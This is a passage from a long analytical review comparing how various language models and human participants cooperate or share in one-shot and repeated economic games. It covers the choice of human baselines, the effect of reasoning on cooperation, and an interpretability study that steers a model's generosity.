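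The third method added a reasoning guide with instructions to group the four outcomes by the model's own action and compare the payoffs within each group. Llama then cooperated more where S was at least as large as T and less where T was larger than R. In the last method, Qwen also checked the reasoning. The researchers threw out any answer that contained false arithmetic, a misreading of the rules or a conclusion that contradicted its argument, and ran the game again. With this check, Llama's pattern of cooperation looked much like the human one.

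Cera Palatsi and colleagues think a model forced to answer in one word relies on superficial patterns, and that writing out an explanation makes its choices more consistent. They compare the final check to the attention checks that survey researchers use to remove careless respondents. Faulty answers kept recurring in some games, so the researchers sometimes had to switch the check off, though never for more than a quarter of the answers in any game.

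### How close the match was

The researchers compared each model with people and with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy if the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is the prediction for rational players who care only about their own points.

| | Average cooperation | Mean squared difference from people | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
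| People | 0.48 | | |
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.031 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.065 | 0.79 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | 0.091 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.78 |

The correlation measures whether a model cooperates more in the games where people cooperate more. It can be high even if the model cooperates too much or too little in every game. The mean squared difference also counts errors in the overall level of cooperation. Its square root, a typical error for a single game, is about 18 percentage points for Llama, 25 for Qwen, 30 for Mistral and 31 for the equilibrium prediction.

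Llama was therefore much closer to people than the standard theory was, though an error of 18 points is not small. Part of that error is chance, since 20 plays of a game give only a rough estimate of a cooperation rate, but chance can account for at most 0.0125 of Llama's mean squared error of 0.031. Qwen was closer to the equilibrium than to people, with a correlation of 0.93.

### The prisoner's dilemmas in the grid

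The averages in the table cover all 121 games, so they are not cooperation rates for the prisoner's dilemma. Only 25 of the games are prisoner's dilemmas, those with S from 0 to 4 and T from 11 to 15. The equilibrium player defects in all 25 but still averages 0.50 over the whole grid, slightly more than people do, because it cooperates in games where cooperating earns more.

The paper gives no separate rate for the prisoner's dilemmas, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Both people and Llama cooperated very often in the 21 games where S is at least as large as T. If they had always cooperated there, people would have averaged 37% in the other 100 games and Llama 28%. People cooperated at fairly similar rates across those 100 games, though slightly less in the prisoner's dilemmas. Llama cooperated clearly less wherever T was larger than R, which includes every prisoner's dilemma.

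Llama therefore probably cooperated less than people in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Qwen followed the equilibrium closely, so it must have defected in most of these games. Only Mistral could have cooperated more than people, as Mei and colleagues found GPT-4 did. Mistral's average was so high that it must have cooperated at least 39% of the time in the 55 games where T is larger than R, though 25 of those are snowdrift games.

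### What a match shows after so much refinement

Cera Palatsi and colleagues changed their procedure many times. When researchers keep changing a procedure until the results look human, the match may reflect their persistence more than the model's behavior. But two of the changes corrected misunderstandings of the rules, which is reasonable before comparing a model with people who presumably understood them. The models had been cooperating in the hope of influencing later rounds, so the researchers stressed that the game had only one round. The models had also been defecting in order to win, so the researchers explained that beating the other player earned nothing.

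The researchers tried several versions of the reasoning guide and the checking prompt, and kept those that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T. They chose this criterion because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice in those games, and were not directly selecting for resemblance to people. But high cooperation in those games is also the clearest feature of the human data, so part of the match comes from the selection, and the agreement in the other 100 games is better evidence.

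The checking prompt uses six worked examples to show Qwen which answers to accept, and only one of them is a prisoner's dilemma. In that example, with S = 1 and T = 15, the approved answer is to defect. The written criteria concern errors and don't mention generosity, but the example could still have made Qwen more likely to accept defection. The paper does not report whether the check removed more cooperative answers than selfish ones, so its effect on Llama's cooperation rate is unknown.

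The procedure does not by itself produce a human pattern, since Mistral and Qwen went through it too and gave quite different results. But testing three models gave three chances of finding one that resembled people. The results show that one small model, questioned and filtered in a particular way, came fairly close to one human group.

### Predictions for games nobody had played

Cera Palatsi and colleagues accept that only new human experiments can settle the matter. They extended S and T to run from 0 to 20, which adds 320 games to the original 121, and recorded what Llama did in them. People had not played the new games, so Llama cannot have memorised human results for them. The researchers then preregistered a human experiment, publishing its design in advance so that nobody could adjust it to suit the results.

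Some of the new games would clearly distinguish Llama's predictions from those of the standard theory. When S and T are both 20, the equilibrium has 60% of players cooperating, while Llama cooperates at a high rate whenever S is at least as large as T. The new games would test the prisoner's dilemma less well. Only 25 of the 320 are prisoner's dilemmas, all with a larger temptation than before, and both Llama and the equilibrium predict little cooperation in them. The paper leaves the human experiment to future work, so its own evidence that Llama matches human play comes entirely from the games used to develop the method.

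Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, explain why it matters to test models on new games. Suppose people give between 6 and 9 dollars in a 20-dollar dictator game. A model told to pick a random number from 6 to 9 would match them perfectly, and would also match new players of the same game. But the instruction is useless when the dictator has only 5 dollars. An instruction such as "you are self-interested but fair" might work in both games, but we can't tell from the 20-dollar data alone which instruction is better.

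They ran such a test on their own method with GPT-4o. They wrote personas that differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned about the other player, and fitted a mixture of these personas to fewer than 200 human choices in a single game. Months later, they defined a collection of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and recruited people to play them. In the average game, the fitted mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions did, and 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did.

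This is the strongest evidence that fitted personas can predict how people behave in unfamiliar situations. Most of it concerns strategic reasoning rather than kindness to strangers, although Manning and Horton also report large improvements in a preregistered test on new allocation games, which are closer to the dictator game. In both cases, the improvement is relative to the uninstructed model. Researchers therefore seem able to make a model resemble people by using suitable instructions and human data, but this gives little reason to expect the same resemblance from a chatbot in ordinary use.

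### The same small models in a longer game

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen in 2026 and got very different results. Its prompt described the model as a human decision-maker with a limited ability to calculate, and required a single-letter answer. Llama cooperated more than people in most rounds. Qwen, which had followed the equilibrium closely in the festival games, cooperated in every round, whether its partner stayed the same or changed.

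The answer format may be part of the reason, but the games also differed. They lasted 100 rounds, and the model was told to maximise its total score, which can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. The study does not report first-round cooperation rates or include a one-shot game. Qwen cooperated in every round of both settings, including the first, but that gives only one first-round observation per setting. It also earned exactly 3 points in every round, so its partners never defected, and the results don't show how it would have treated a defector.

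## The case that models differ too much for any general claim

Differences between models can be as large as the difference between Qwen's two sets of results. Several researchers take this as evidence that language models have no common level of cooperation to compare with the human one. On this view, the level depends on which company built the model, its generation and whether the company trained it to reason.

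### Twenty-five models in repeated games

Affonso gathered the widest evidence by testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved much alike in many of these games. When players gained by coordinating, for example, the success rate was between 62% and 85% for every model. But the models differed widely in how often they cooperated. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated in 1.5% of its choices, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%.

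These rates pool ten games, and only four are prisoner's dilemmas. In all four, R = 3 and S = 0, while T ranges from 4 to 7. Three others are public goods games, and the rest concern a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the number of rounds in advance and repeated the full history before each choice, so none of the 25 figures is a one-shot cooperation rate.

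| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

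OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, falling from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% for the Minis and from 15.1% to 1.5% for the Nanos. Google's later Flash models cooperated more than its earlier ones. Anthropic's four larger models had cooperation rates within 2.5 percentage points of one another, about 30 points above the small Haiku's.

The larger models from OpenAI and Google don't follow the trends seen in the small models. GPT-5.4 cooperated only about five points less than GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.3 cooperated far less than either. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

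Part of the gap between Anthropic's small and large models probably comes from their partners. The smaller models in the table played against one another, against copies of themselves, and against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move. The larger models played only against the scripted strategies. Most models cooperate far more after a partner has cooperated. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, and the figures for Haiku 4.5 were 68.5% and 5.1%. Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with only 50% for Haiku's.

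If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated in 0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1%, or about 51%, of the rounds after the first. It actually cooperated in about 37% of those rounds, and Opus in 68%. Different partners could therefore account for nearly half of the gap. This estimate may overstate the partners' effect, because tit-for-tat cooperates only with a player who cooperates, so some of the cooperation Opus met was a response to its own.

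GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1% of rounds even after a partner had cooperated, so its partners' behavior cannot explain its low cooperation rate. Cooperation rates still ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% among the 16 models that played under the same design as Nano.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The published rates support this only weakly. Differences between developers account for about 40% of the variance across the 25 models, but if the same models were sorted at random into seven groups of the same sizes, differences between those groups would account for 25% on average. OpenAI's models cover almost the same range as Google's, so knowing which of the two companies built a model does little to help predict how it will play. Anthropic's larger models do stand out, even among the large models that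 faced only scripted partners.

Models from different developers cooperated at almost the same rate in another repeated game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56.7% of its choices, GPT-5.2 in 54.4% and Gemini 3 in 52.3%. The partner's strategy mattered far more, as the three models together cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones.

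### Ten models and villagers in Northeast India

Solomon Polachek, Kenneth Romano and Ozlem Tonguc found large differences between models in one-shot games. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, they had ten models divide sums of 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 rupees, both as dictators and as ultimatum proposers. They sampled each condition 150 times, and in half of the conditions the prompt first gave the model 493 rupees of its own.

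The human offers come from an earlier ultimatum experiment in villages in Northeast India, where 20,000 rupees was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. On average, villagers offered 24% of the smallest sum and 12% of the largest. They did not play the dictator game, so the human comparison covers ultimatum offers only. The table shows averages across the four sums the villagers faced, weighted equally.

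| | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers | | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |

At all four sums, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered more than the villagers, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less.

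Only five models, from GPT-5.1 down to DeepSeek-R1 in the table, offered more when the other side could refuse. Polachek and colleagues think the other five failed to grasp the strategic difference between the games. Another possible explanation is the wording of the instructions. They come from the Indian experiment, whose designers wanted to draw out low offers. Both versions recommend offering the minimum, but only the ultimatum version includes the argument that a responder who cares about money will accept anything. A model influenced by that argument would offer less in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 split the money equally in both games when Mei and colleagues tested it. With these instructions, it still gave 49% as dictator but offered only 23% as proposer.

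DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave nothing in almost every dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. Its written reasoning weighs the advice in the instructions against the risk of rejection. In one 20-rupee game, the reasoning mentions what people usually offer, considers amounts from 1 to 10 rupees and settles on 5.

Small changes to the prompt moved some models from one side of the human level to the other. Every prompt began with a request to respond as if human, and repeating that request just before the answer raised Kimi K1.5's average ultimatum offer by about 30 percentage points, from well below the villagers' offers to well above them. The repetition raised Opus 4.1's offer by about 21 points and lowered Sonnet 4.5's by about 7. Telling the models they already had 493 rupees lowered offers from nine of the ten, although prior wealth made no clear difference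 to the villagers' offers.

The identifiers listed for the models suggest that "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5 and "GPT-5.1" was the original GPT-5. If so, a model that cooperated in 70.4% of its choices in Affonso's games gave away only 4% in the dictator game here.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning reduces cooperation. They paired four chat models with reasoning models from the same developers and drew 100 answers from each model in each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. The payoffs are therefore T = 300, R = 200, P = 100 and S = 0. In the public goods game, four players can each contribute 100 points. The total is doubled and split equally among the four,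 so a contributor gets back only half of her own contribution.

| | Dictator gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
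| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The last two columns give cooperation rates. The reasoning version gave or cooperated less in all twelve comparisons, though a few of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. The games were not strictly one-shot, because the prompt described future interaction as "uncertain" instead of ruling it out. But both models in each pair received the same prompt, so this can't easily explain the differences between them.

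Reasoning doesn't explain all the differences in the table. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 even with extended thinking. The Claude comparison is also the best controlled, because it uses the same model with extended thinking on and off. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in many other ways that OpenAI has not published, so their 79-point gap shows only a correlation between reasoning training and defection.

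DeepSeek-V3 shows another odd pattern. It gave away almost half of its points as a dictator but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The points lost by cooperating cannot explain the difference, since the partner gains two for each one lost. A rule of dividing money equally would fit both results, because it doesn't clearly apply in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players start with 100 points.

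### Making one model write out its reasoning

Li and Shirado tested whether the way a model reaches its answer affects how much it cooperates, varying only that procedure and keeping the model and the game fixed. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of one-shot public goods games when it answered in a single step. Its cooperation rate fell by about 60% when it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning before choosing, and was 33% with 15 steps. The rate also fell, to about 40%, when they asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again.

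This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of GPT-4o with o1, because the extra steps must have caused the change. It is less clear what about the steps caused it. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and in one example they ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest, although the prompt had set no such goal. A request to reconsider may also suggest that the first answer was wrong, and a rate that starts at 96% can hardly rise. But doubt alone should push the choices toward an even split, and both procedures took GPT-4o below 50%.

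The results from repeated games are mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Four chat models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3. Rewards, punishment and later rounds can all make contributing worthwhile for a selfish player, so these figures are weak evidence about kindness in one-shot games.

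Some results complicate the idea that more reasoning always means less cooperation. o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. In Affonso's games, switching on reasoning lowered Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by only half a point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by two. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. This is not surprising, because a player who thinks carefully about a repeated game can find selfish reasons to cooperate.

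### The same models in different orders

Several models appear in more than one of these studies. If cooperativeness were a stable trait, the same models should rank near the top each time.

The same model can cooperate often in one study and rarely in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas but in only 8.3% of its choices in Affonso's games. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated 3% and 31.0% of the time in the same two studies, so the order of the two models reversed. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most in the public goods game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, at 18.7 tokens out of 20, but cooperated in only 19.9% of its choices in Affonso's games. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% as a dictator in Li and Shirado's study and nothing when the Indian instructions recommended the minimum.

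The payoffs, wording and number of rounds all differed. Li and Shirado also listed cooperation as Option A every time, while Affonso shuffled the options. It is hard to say which difference mattered most. If two models can swap ranks when the test changes, their scores depend partly on the test, and not only on the pattern of play that Affonso calls a model's "strategic personality". The case against a general claim is therefore stronger than Affonso makes it, because even a claim about one named model needs a description of the game and the prompt.

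### The newest models in one-shot games

The most recent one-shot results look surprisingly uniform. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a simplified trust game. All of the modern models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* The newest included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.20. Eight of the nine defected essentially every time in a standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma, though the team drew only ten answers per model. The ninth, GPT-4o from 2024, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

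Both teams told the models to maximise their own points. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting follows that instruction correctly. The results therefore show that newer models can identify the selfish choice and will make it when told to, but not what they would do with the goal left open, as in Li and Shirado's prompts. People in economic experiments usually decide for themselves how much to care about the other player, so a cooperation rate measured under this instruction is hard to compare with a human one.

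The models differed again when Kundu and colleagues told them how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. Suppose a player thinks that its partner will make the same choice with probability b and will otherwise defect. In this game T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Cooperating earns 2 points if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2b. Defecting earns 1 point, because the partner then defects either way. Even a player who cares only about its own points therefore does better by cooperating when b is above one half.

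Six of the nine models followed roughly the same pattern, always defecting at 0% similarity and reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and fell back to zero above that. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level.

The models' written reasoning referred constantly to their own gain and hardly ever to the joint total. They seem to differ on whether a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do, a long-standing dispute in decision theory. Two models can therefore cooperate at very different rates even if they are equally kind.

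*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests still newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It uses a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must pay enough into a common fund to avert a shared loss, so it gives no one-shot cooperation rate for two players. The results depended heavily on which models shared a group. Groups combining Claude Haiku 4.5 with Grok 4.20 scored 100, while groups combining Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with Qwen3-235B scored 9.

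### What in training could produce the differences?

Affonso suspects that much of the variation comes from how developers teach models good conduct, but accepts that the data are not enough to identify the cause. Models from different companies differ in training text, size, human feedback and much else at once. Two generations of one company's models may also differ in all of these ways.

A more direct test would give the same one-shot games to a base model and to the chat model built from it. Affonso, Li and Shirado, and Polachek and colleagues all tested chat or reasoning models, so none of them can separate the effects of the two stages of training. The nearest evidence that Affonso cites comes from moral dilemmas, where training on human feedback made models more biased toward inaction than base models. This kind of training can evidently change a model's choices, but a bias toward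 inaction is not evidence about whether the training makes a model share more money.

Li and Shirado offer a conjecture that would explain both halves of their results. Human feedback may reward generous-sounding answers, which would make chat models cooperative when they answer quickly. Reasoning methods descend partly from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and the models may have inherited that competitive approach. The part about poker seems unnecessary, since defecting is the selfish choice in any one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The open question is why reasoning models adopt a selfish goal when the prompt doesn't set one.

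### Changing a model's generosity from the inside

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, by Shuhuai Zhang, Shu Wang and colleagues, alters the internal activity of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and measures how its giving changes. As a dictator, the model gave 46.4% on average under a neutral prompt. Describing the player as "generous" raised this to 49.1%, and changing "generous" to "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%.

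The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into very many features, few of which are active at once. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. Some were also active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and others in tasks that need quick associations.

Next, they ran the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the features linked to multi-step reasoning cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a nearly equal number linked to quick associations cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing features chosen at random from the rest cut it by 0.6. The prompt stayed the same, so the replaced features must have caused the change.

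The team also combined the features into a single adjustment for use in other games. Without it, Llama invested 16.4% of its money in a trust game. Adjusting toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and adjusting toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. The same adjustment hardly changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles with numerical solutions, so it was not just making every number larger.

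These experiments establish a cause of giving in one small model. They do not show how training created the features, and they cannot explain why Llama plays differently from GPT-5 Nano. The results also fit poorly with the idea that models give spontaneously and become greedy when they calculate. In Llama, the features that promoted words such as "split" and "equal" belonged mostly to the multi-step reasoning group, while the self-interested features were spread across both groups.

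### What remains of the claim about chat models

A low cooperation rate for GPT-5 Nano does not contradict what Mei and colleagues found for GPT-4, because they made no claim about AI in general. Other chat models from the following two years mostly behaved as their results would suggest, though DeepSeek-V3 is a clear exception. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each cooperated in at least 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-4 gave away almost half of the money as a dictator even when the instructions recommended the minimum.

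The broader claim could still hold if models differ widely but all cooperate more than people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Phi was the least cooperative model when partners changed, yet it cooperated in 50% of those rounds, well above the human rate. With a fixed partner, however, Phi cooperated in only 28% of rounds, half as often as people did.

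A general claim fails only if some models cooperate less than people in a comparable game. In Affonso's games, 14 models cooperated more than the 37% human average and 11 cooperated less, but that comparison is doubtful because the games were repeated. Li and Shirado provide better evidence. In their one-shot games, the reasoning models o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 each cooperated at most 16% of the time, well below the human rates of 37% and 45% that the 2023 studies used.

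If the claim covers only particular chat models, these results don't contradict it, but it becomes less useful to anyone choosing a model today. A company that tested GPT-4o Mini in Affonso's games and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would have seen the model's cooperation rate fall from 50.3% to 6.3%.

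## Which human results are the right comparison

To say that a model cooperates more than people, a researcher has to pick a human rate for comparison. For the prisoner's dilemma, Brookins and DeBacker picked 37%, and Mei and colleagues picked 45%. In 1995, David Sally pooled 37 studies and found cooperation rates from 5% to 97%, with an average of 47%. Some of that range comes from whether players could talk to each other, but human rates also differ widely when nobody can talk. Whether a model appears to cooperate more than people can therefore depend on which human rate the researcher picks.

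### A better reward for cooperating

Charness and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on how payoffs affect cooperation, because each of their 348 students made only one choice. The four versions of their game differed only in R, with T fixed at 7 dollars, P at 2 and S at 1.

| R | K-index | Students who cooperated | Lead of a model at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.17 | 23% | 42 points |
| $4 | 0.33 | 34% | 31 points |
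| $5 | 0.50 | 51% | 14 points |
| $6 | 0.67 | 60% | 5 points |

Anatol Rapoport proposed the K-index in 1967 as a predictor of cooperation:

K = (R − P) / (T − S).

K is the amount each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. With R at 5 dollars, K is (5 − 2) / (7 − 1), or 0.5.

The last column uses GPT-3.5's 65% cooperation rate from Brookins and DeBacker's study. GPT-3.5 looks nearly three times as cooperative as the students who played for R = 3. Its lead over those who played for R = 6 is about as large as the standard error for a group of 86 students. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate might also change with the payoffs, so the column doesn't predict how it would play these four games.

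Much of the effect seems to come from what people expect others to do. After choosing, the students guessed what share of the others had cooperated, and a guess within five points earned 3 dollars. Only one of the 24 who guessed below 10% had cooperated, while all 12 who guessed 90% or more had. An extra dollar of R raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points overall, but by only 3 or 4 points among students with the same expectations.

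People may adjust their guesses to justify what they have just done. But another 199 people, who guessed without playing, also expected more cooperation when R was higher. Human cooperation rates therefore depend partly on what players believe about their group, and those beliefs can differ between studies with the same payoffs.

K is a crude summary, because very different games can have the same K. With payoffs of 7, 4, 2 and 1, a player gains 3 dollars by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 dollar by cooperating with a defector. With payoffs of 7, 6, 4 and 1, the gain is 1 dollar and the loss is 3. K is 0.33 in both games, but a greedy player would have more reason to defect in the first, and a fearful player would have more reason to defect in the second.

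### Where the 37% comes from

Affonso attributes the 37% to Mengel, as do Lu and colleagues. The abstract of Mengel's meta-study reports which payoffs best predict cooperation but gives no average. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Mengel describes the data as 96 different games from six countries. On average, fewer than 40 people played each game.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of these games in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. They re-analysed the 73 games that people had played either once or with partners who changed at random. When partners change, players make a series of choices, often seeing the results as they go, and Gächter and colleagues cite three such experiments in which earlier outcomes affected later choices. So some of the "one-shot" cooperation rates come from people who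 had already learned something about how others play.

Seven of the 73 games fail the condition T > R > P > S. In some of them, S equals P, so a player gains nothing by defecting against a defector. In two others, S is larger than P, which makes them snowdrift games. Only 36 games also meet a second common condition, 2R > T + S. When a game fails this second condition, a pair earns at least as much when one player cooperates and the other defects as when both cooperate, so even a player who cares about the joint total has less reason to cooperate.

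The number 0.370 does appear in the re-analysis, but as part of a formula fitted to the 73 games:

cooperation rate = 0.370 − 0.255 × risk + 0.003 × temptation + 0.291 × efficiency.

Here risk is (P − S)/P, temptation is (T − R)/T and efficiency is (R − P)/R. The 0.370 is the regression constant, the predicted rate when all three are zero. That would require all four payoffs to be equal, so the constant can't serve as an average human rate. Its match with the 37% may be a coincidence, since the true average of the games could easily be close to that number. For a textbook prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula predicts 31%.

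Payoffs explain only about a third of the variation between these games. The experiments also differed in their instructions, procedures and players.

### The same eight games with different people

Gächter and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with 1,993 people in total. In the first, 62 people each played 15 games in a laboratory, and cooperation ranged from 37% to 77% depending on the payoffs. They then designed eight games in which risk, temptation and efficiency varied independently, and gave them to one group of students at the University of Nottingham and two groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

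| | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 162 | 160 | 1,609 |
| Lowest rate in any game | 28% | 40% | 47% |
| Highest rate in any game | 49% | 60% | 64% |
| Average over the games | 37% | 49% | 55% |

The students cooperated 37% of the time on average, but the rate in any single game may differ. About two thirds of the students cooperated in some games and defected in others, a quarter always defected, and 8% always cooperated.

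The first and last columns differ by 18 points, even though the payoffs were the same. Some of the gap reflects differences between the players. The online workers were a more varied group than the students, and Gächter and colleagues cite several studies in which older people cooperated more than younger ones. The rest may come from playing one game instead of eight. People who played several games cooperated less in the later ones, even though nobody learned the results until the end.

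When each draw comes from a fresh session, the model plays one game with no experience, which is closest to the design in the last column. GPT-3.5's lead over people is also smallest in that column. Its 65% cooperation rate is 10 points above the human average and only one point above the highest human rate. If all its unclear replies were defections, its rate would be about 47%, equal to the lowest human rate.

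The last column may be unreliable, though. These workers responded less to the payoffs than the other groups did, and most of them expected their partner to choose whichever option was labeled A. They had to pass eight comprehension questions first, so they probably understood the rules. But anyone who then chose without much thought would push the rate toward 50%, and random choices alone could produce a baseline near 50%.

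Of the three indices, only efficiency raised cooperation in both the eight-game and the one-game experiments. Temptation reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games but had no clear effect on people who saw only one. People may need to compare games before they notice how large a temptation is.

Across the three groups, an increase of 0.1 in the K-index was associated with about 3 more points of cooperation, compared with nearly 8 points in the four games that Charness and colleagues ran in California. The index can help rank games within a study, but it can't convert a cooperation rate from one study into a rate for another.

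### Placing the models' games on the scale

In the MobLab game that Mei and colleagues used, T is 700 dollars, R is 400, P is 300 and S is zero. K is therefore 100/700, or 0.14, which is lower than in any of the four California games. MobLab's players cooperated 45% of the time, whereas a straight line through the California results would predict about 21% and the formula fitted to Mengel's games gives 19%.

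Two of Gächter and colleagues' eight games closely match MobLab's. All three games have the same gain to a player from defecting against a cooperator and the same gain to the pair from cooperating. The loss from cooperating with a defector is slightly smaller than in MobLab's game in one of the two and slightly larger in the other.

| | T − R | R − P | P − S | Human cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
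| Gächter and colleagues, game 7 | 300 | 100 | 220 | 28% of students, 45% and 56% of online workers |
| MobLab | 300 | 100 | 300 | 45% of players |
| Gächter and colleagues, game 8 | 300 | 100 | 360 | 28% of students, 42% and 53% of online workers |

These are the best human benchmarks for the MobLab game as a one-shot choice, though payoffs were in points with a different cash value. Based on them, any human rate from 28% to 56% seems defensible.

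GPT-4's 92% is at least 36 points above all of these, so it cooperates much more than the average person under any reasonable baseline. GPT-3.5, at 77% in the same game, is at least 21 points above them. The choice of baseline matters more for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which cooperated in 60% of 50 replies when Xie and colleagues tested it. That is 32 points above the Nottingham students but only 4 to 7 points above the workers who played one game. With a standard error of 7 points, the smaller gap could easily be chance.

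Brookins and DeBacker's game is harder to compare with the human results, because Lu and colleagues reproduce the prompt with letters instead of amounts. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, K would be 0.4 and the California line would predict 41% cooperation. That line reaches GPT-3.5's rate of 65% only when K is about 0.72, higher than in any of the games so far. GPT-3.5 therefore probably cooperated more than American students would have, unless the payoffs favored cooperation unusually strongly. The evidence that it cooperated more than online workers would have is much weaker, since 64% of them cooperated in a game where K was 0.52.

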